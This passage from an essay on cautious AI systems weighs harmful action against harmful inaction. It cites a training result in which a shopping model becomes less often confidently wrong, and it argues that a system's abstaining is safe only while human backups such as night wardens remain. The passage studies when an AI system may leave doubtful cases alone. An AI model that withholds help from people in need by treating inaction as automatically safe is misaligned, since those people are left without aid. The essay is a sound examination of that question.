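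Many people would also accept some extra deaths from inaction to avoid deaths that the system causes, as a harm-averse system does, though the man on the floor has little reason to agree. A more practical argument for weighing harmful actions somewhat more heavily is that other people can still step in when a system fails to help, but a wrong action may take away their chance to do so, for example by moving the man away from the neighbors who used to check on him.

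Dai's group provides some evidence of what an AI system gives up by being cautious. They trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to identify what shoppers wanted. Before training, it was confident and wrong in 53% of conversations and confident and right in 11%. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 19% and 17%. If the model acted only when confident, it would now act in 36% of conversations instead of 64%, but it would be right in 47% of those instead of 17%. That is clearly an improvement for shoppers. Whether it would be an improvement for people in danger depends on what happens to them when the model doesn't act.

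Whether an AI system can safely leave doubtful cases alone depends on who else is looking after the people involved. When a town council first installs a system, the night wardens are still making their rounds, so a cautious system can leave doubtful cases to them. If the council later dismisses the wardens because the system has done so well, nobody handles the doubtful cases it leaves alone, and switching it off no longer restores the town's earlier service.
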